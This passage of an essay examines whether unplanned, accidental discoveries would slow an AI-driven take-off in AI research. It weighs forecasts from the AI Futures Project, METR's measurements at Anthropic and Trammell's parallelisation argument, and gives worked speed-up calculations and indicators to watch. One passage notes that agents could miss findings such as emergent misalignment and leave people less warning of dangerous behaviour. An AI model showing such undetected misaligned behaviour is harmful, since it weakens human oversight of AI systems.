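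In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its settings to assume that a top researcher gets about four times as much from each experiment as a median researcher. Its modellers also added the time needed to retrain a model with each new method, which makes take-off somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, allowed for delays that nobody had thought of by setting a minimum take-off time of six months in a quarter of simulations. An accidental discovery that takes years to understand would cause this kind of delay, but six months would be too short to cover it.

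This model accounts for accidents mostly through taste, since learning from an experiment includes noticing that something odd happened. The evidence on AI taste doesn't cover this kind of noticing. Lifland raised his settings because of a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, which also influenced Halstead's settings. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. Such a test can reward an agent for choosing the better of two experiments, but not for noticing something whose value the test's designers didn't know.

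An agent could therefore match a top researcher on measured taste and still overlook most accidents. The factor of four suggests an upper limit on the loss for an agent that notices accidents as well as a median researcher and matches a top researcher in everything else. Its loss would probably be much smaller, but an agent worse than a median researcher at noticing accidents could lose more.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The model used trends in computing power and algorithms to predict more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, without assuming that AI would develop superhuman research taste. In most simulations, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Any effect of accidental discoveries would be included in the trend in algorithms,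 not modeled separately.

### What the measured speed-up leaves open

The latest forecasts are much more aggressive, largely because of new evidence from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining performance data, computing power and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The METR staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

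METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an estimate ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when the comparison included models from other companies. The assessment also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

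Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In December 2025, Lifland had expected even the easier milestone of automated coding only in mid-2032. The forecast has moved by five years in eleven months, so it has larger problems than how it treats unplanned discovery.

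Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical.

The acceleration is good evidence that AI can speed up directed research, but much weaker evidence about accidental discovery, because METR mostly measured progress on tasks with clear answers. It also occurred at a company where human researchers still read many of the results. If they catch most of the useful unexpected results, the pace could hold up now and slow after they leave. Extrapolating to full automation means assuming that agents will take over noticing these results as smoothly as they took over coding.

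### The case for bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that more research does not necessarily mean faster progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they think the field has always concentrated on popular ideas and neglected unfashionable ones. For decades it neglected neural networks, the basis of all current language models. On this view, a million AI agents could publish many improvements to today's methods without finding the better methods that should replace them.

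Modellers can reply that the growth equation already allows for crowding, because a λ below 1 means each extra researcher adds less than the last. A developer can also assign some of its agents to unfashionable ideas, whereas a young scientist who worked on them might ruin their career. But the developer has to want this, and its agents have to recognise which unfashionable ideas are worth more effort.

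Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a low λ does not fully account for the limits on parallel research, because however low it is, the equation still implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers using today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

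Trammell therefore proposes that research effort can grow only as fast as the scarcer of two inputs, researchers and the technology for dividing and combining their work. If that technology keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than their number grows, but faster than technology in general, a take-off still occurs but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is probable.

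Parallel work helps with some parts of accidental discovery more than others. Thousands of agents can search the same logs at once, but the experiments that follow up a finding often have to be done in order, because each depends on the last. For example, Lewis Thomas had no reason to give his rabbits vitamin A until he knew that papain had damaged their cartilage.

Computing power is the other main bottleneck. Economists often represent two inputs that depend on each other with a formula like this:

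Speed = (½ × *C*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*C* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either limits progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a value of −0.2, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. In the version above, which gives the two inputs equal weight, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about 6 times faster, and a millionfold increase makes it about 24 times faster. If ρ is −1, even unlimited labour can only double the speed.

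It is uncertain how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from data on AI companies. In one version of the analysis, labour could easily replace computing power. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest models, it could hardly do so at all. AI researchers also disagree. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones, since some algorithms work only at large scale. Some surprises also appear only in large models, and extra agents would not reduce the computing power needed to find them.

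Defenders of the take-off argument reply that the formula gives absurd answers when the inputs change a lot. It treats labour and computing power alike, so at a ρ of −0.2 it also implies that an AI company whose only computer is a person with an abacus would progress at most 32 times faster if given unlimited modern chips. The true figure would be far higher, so the formula can't be trusted far from present conditions. But the example also suggests that computing power matters a great deal, which makes it less helpful to the defenders.

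A better reply is that researchers adapt. Lifland expects that a project with vast amounts of AI labour would shift to research that needs more thought and fewer large experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed also expected AI to design experiments and allocate computing power better, and to remove subtle bugs. Each change would get more from the same computers, though removing every bug would also remove an occasional lucky mistake. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

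### If accidents do not speed up

A simpler formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives a sense of how much a bottleneck could matter. Suppose that a share *s* of current progress depends on accidents, that accidents arrive no faster than before, and that everything else runs *k* times faster. (This *k* is unrelated to the one in the growth equation.) The total speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

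If *k* is 100 and *s* is 0.05, progress is about 17 times faster. If *s* is 0.33, it is only 3 times faster, and making the rest of research a million times faster would hardly change that. But automation would probably speed up accidents too, because agents run more experiments. If accidents came 10 times faster, the speed-up in the second case would rise from 3 to about 25.

These inputs are illustrative. The 33% from Aslan and colleagues' count of NIH papers is not a suitable value for *s*, because it measures changes of subject, including planned ones, rather than how much progress depended on accidents.

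For AI research, a better starting point is that two directed innovations account for 88% of the measured gains in training efficiency. If accidents had produced all of the other 12%, which is very unlikely, *s* would be 0.12 and the total speed-up about 8 times.

The formula also assumes that nothing can replace accidental findings, so research has to wait for them. But directed research might reach the same level of technology by another route. If accidental and directed progress simply add together, the slow accidental part doesn't hold back the rest. With *s* at 0.33, the total is then 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 100, or about 67 times the original rate.

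| Assumption (*k* = 100) | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents come no faster, and nothing replaces them | 17 times | 3 times |
| Accidents come 10 times faster, and nothing replaces them | 69 times | 25 times |
| Accidents come no faster, but directed research can replace them | 95 times | 67 times |

For an *s* of 0.33, whether directed research can replace accidents changes the forecast by a factor of more than 20, so it matters more than the exact size of *s*. The case histories suggest that this varies by discovery. Dicke's group would have found the microwave background deliberately within about a year, but half a century of scattered observations of mould had not produced an antibiotic.

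The speed-up seen so far fits both cases. An overall speed-up of 1.7 times is consistent with an *s* of 0.05 if the rest of research runs about 1.8 times faster, and with 0.33 if it runs 2.6 times faster. The two predictions differ clearly only at higher speeds.

### Multiplying the three steps

The assumption that accidents would come 10 times faster also needs checking, because more experiments do not guarantee more discoveries. The rates at which researchers encounter, notice and pursue accidents multiply. Suppose that people run 1,000 experiments. Of these, 1% produce a potentially valuable accident, people notice 30% of the accidents, and they successfully pursue half of those they notice:

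1,000 × 1% × 30% × 50% = 1.5 discoveries

Now suppose that agents run 100,000 experiments. Only 0.1% produce a valuable accident, because many of the experiments are slight variations on one another. The agents notice 5% of the accidents and successfully pursue 20% of those:

100,000 × 0.1% × 5% × 20% = 1 discovery

The agents run a hundred times as many experiments as the people but make fewer accidental discoveries. All of these rates are invented, and no test of current agents has measured them, but they let readers compare the effects of improving each step.

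| Agents' rate raised to the human level | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Encounter, from 0.1% to 1% | 10 |
| Notice, from 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Pursue, from 20% to 50% | 2.5 |
| All three | 150 |

Doubling any one rate doubles the total, so no step is inherently more important than the others. In this example, encounters matter most because the gap between agents and people is largest there. Closing that gap would take more varied experiments and, in a physical laboratory, better instruments. Noticing comes second but may be much easier to improve, since other agents can reread existing records. A developer whose experiments are all software should probably start with noticing.

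If agents noticed more accidents, discovery would soon be limited by how many leads the laboratory could follow up. Agents that noticed 30 of the accidents instead of 5 would also flag many more faults. If the laboratory could follow up only one lead, it would still make at most one discovery, and it might well choose the wrong lead.

The calculation also treats the agents as independent. Suppose the 100 accidents are 10 different ones, each of which turns up in 10 similar experiments. An agent has a 1% chance of noticing an accident and successfully pursuing it (5% × 20%). If the agents decide independently, each of the 10 accidents has about a 9.6% chance of leading to a discovery, so the expected number of discoveries is still about 1. If the agents are copies that always make the same decision, it falls to 0.1. Trammell makes the same point about physicists, suggesting that one Einstein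 working alongside one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. Trammell also expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### Software first, laboratories later

Missing accidents should matter least in a take-off in AI software, because the computer has already recorded much of what happened and an agent can often repeat a strange run within hours. Suppose that following up an oddity takes ten days of analysis and one day of computing. If agents do the analysis 100 times faster, the total time falls tenfold, from 11 days to 1.1.

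A biologist or materials scientist might need the same ten days of analysis and 90 days to grow cultures or age samples. Making the analysis 100 times faster would cut the total from 100 days to 90.1. A company could pay for more laboratories and equipment and follow up many oddities at once, which would produce more discoveries per year, but each would still take about three months. AI could shorten some of these waits by designing faster tests or accurate simulations, but a simulation can't reproduce an effect that nobody knew to include.

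A forecast of AI progress should not be applied directly to medicine or materials. Lifland and Halstead both think that automating the production of computer hardware would speed up the later stages of take-off, but the AI Futures Model does not include this effect. The sooner a take-off depends on new chips, factories or materials, the more it depends on research in which accidental discoveries are slow to follow up.

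Even a software-only take-off could go badly wrong without accidental discoveries. AI capabilities could grow as forecast even if research agents missed findings such as emergent misalignment, and people would then have less warning of dangerous behaviour.

### What should change a forecast

Ordinary measures of AI progress cannot separate planned discoveries from unplanned ones. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Crossing it is a reason to expect faster progress in general, but a twofold speed-up is too small to reveal whether a third of progress depends on accidents.

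More informative observations are possible, and AI companies could make most of them with records they already have or could easily start to keep.

| Observation | Reason to expect a slower take-off | Reason to expect a faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of progress | It levels off at two or three times the old rate while agents take over more of the work | It stays well above three times the old rate for a year or more |
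| Aims and predictions that agents record before each run | Large gains often begin with results that no agent was looking for | Nearly all large gains come from the aims that agents recorded |
| Tests with planted anomalies | Agents keep ignoring them as their other scores rise | Agents notice and pursue them as often as people do |
| Research by growing numbers of agents | Extra agents soon repeat one another's work | Extra agents keep finding different things |
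| Projects in which no person reads the results | They fall behind similar projects with human readers | They keep pace for a year or more |
| New methods tested in small experiments | Many of the best ones work only in large models | Small tests reliably pick out the best ones |

If a third of progress had to wait for accidents that came no faster, the total speed-up could never exceed about three. A pace above three times the old rate would therefore be evidence against this limit, but only if it lasted, since agents could work for some time through ideas that people had already found. It would leave open whether accidents had become more frequent or directed research had replaced them, but a forecast of overall speed would not need to distinguish between the two.

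Trammell proposes a way to make the fourth observation. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. To study accidents too, they could have half the groups use a tenth of their computing power to explore results unrelated to the goal. If those groups fell behind at first but later overtook the others, the exploration would have been worth the computing power. A short test would miss this, much as a three-year evaluation would have missed the benefit of Howard Hughes Medical Institute funding.

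Neither an AI proof of another famous theorem nor a single accidental discovery should change the forecast much. The proof would be further evidence that AI is good at directed discovery, which is no longer in doubt. The accidental discovery would show that agents can make them, but a forecaster also needs to know how many experiments it took and how many similar chances the agents missed. It may also be unclear how much credit the AI deserves. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that experts would often disagree about whether an AI finding was important and how much of it was the AI's own work. The commentary underestimated how soon AI would produce indisputable results in mathematics, but its prediction fits the dispute over ART well.

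*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new evidence may not settle disagreements about automated AI research, and that an extreme take-off could be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It still recommends collecting indicators more systematically. Records of aims and predictions would be especially useful if started now, while people still do part of the research, because once people stop, there will be no human rate of accidental discovery to compare with the automated rate.
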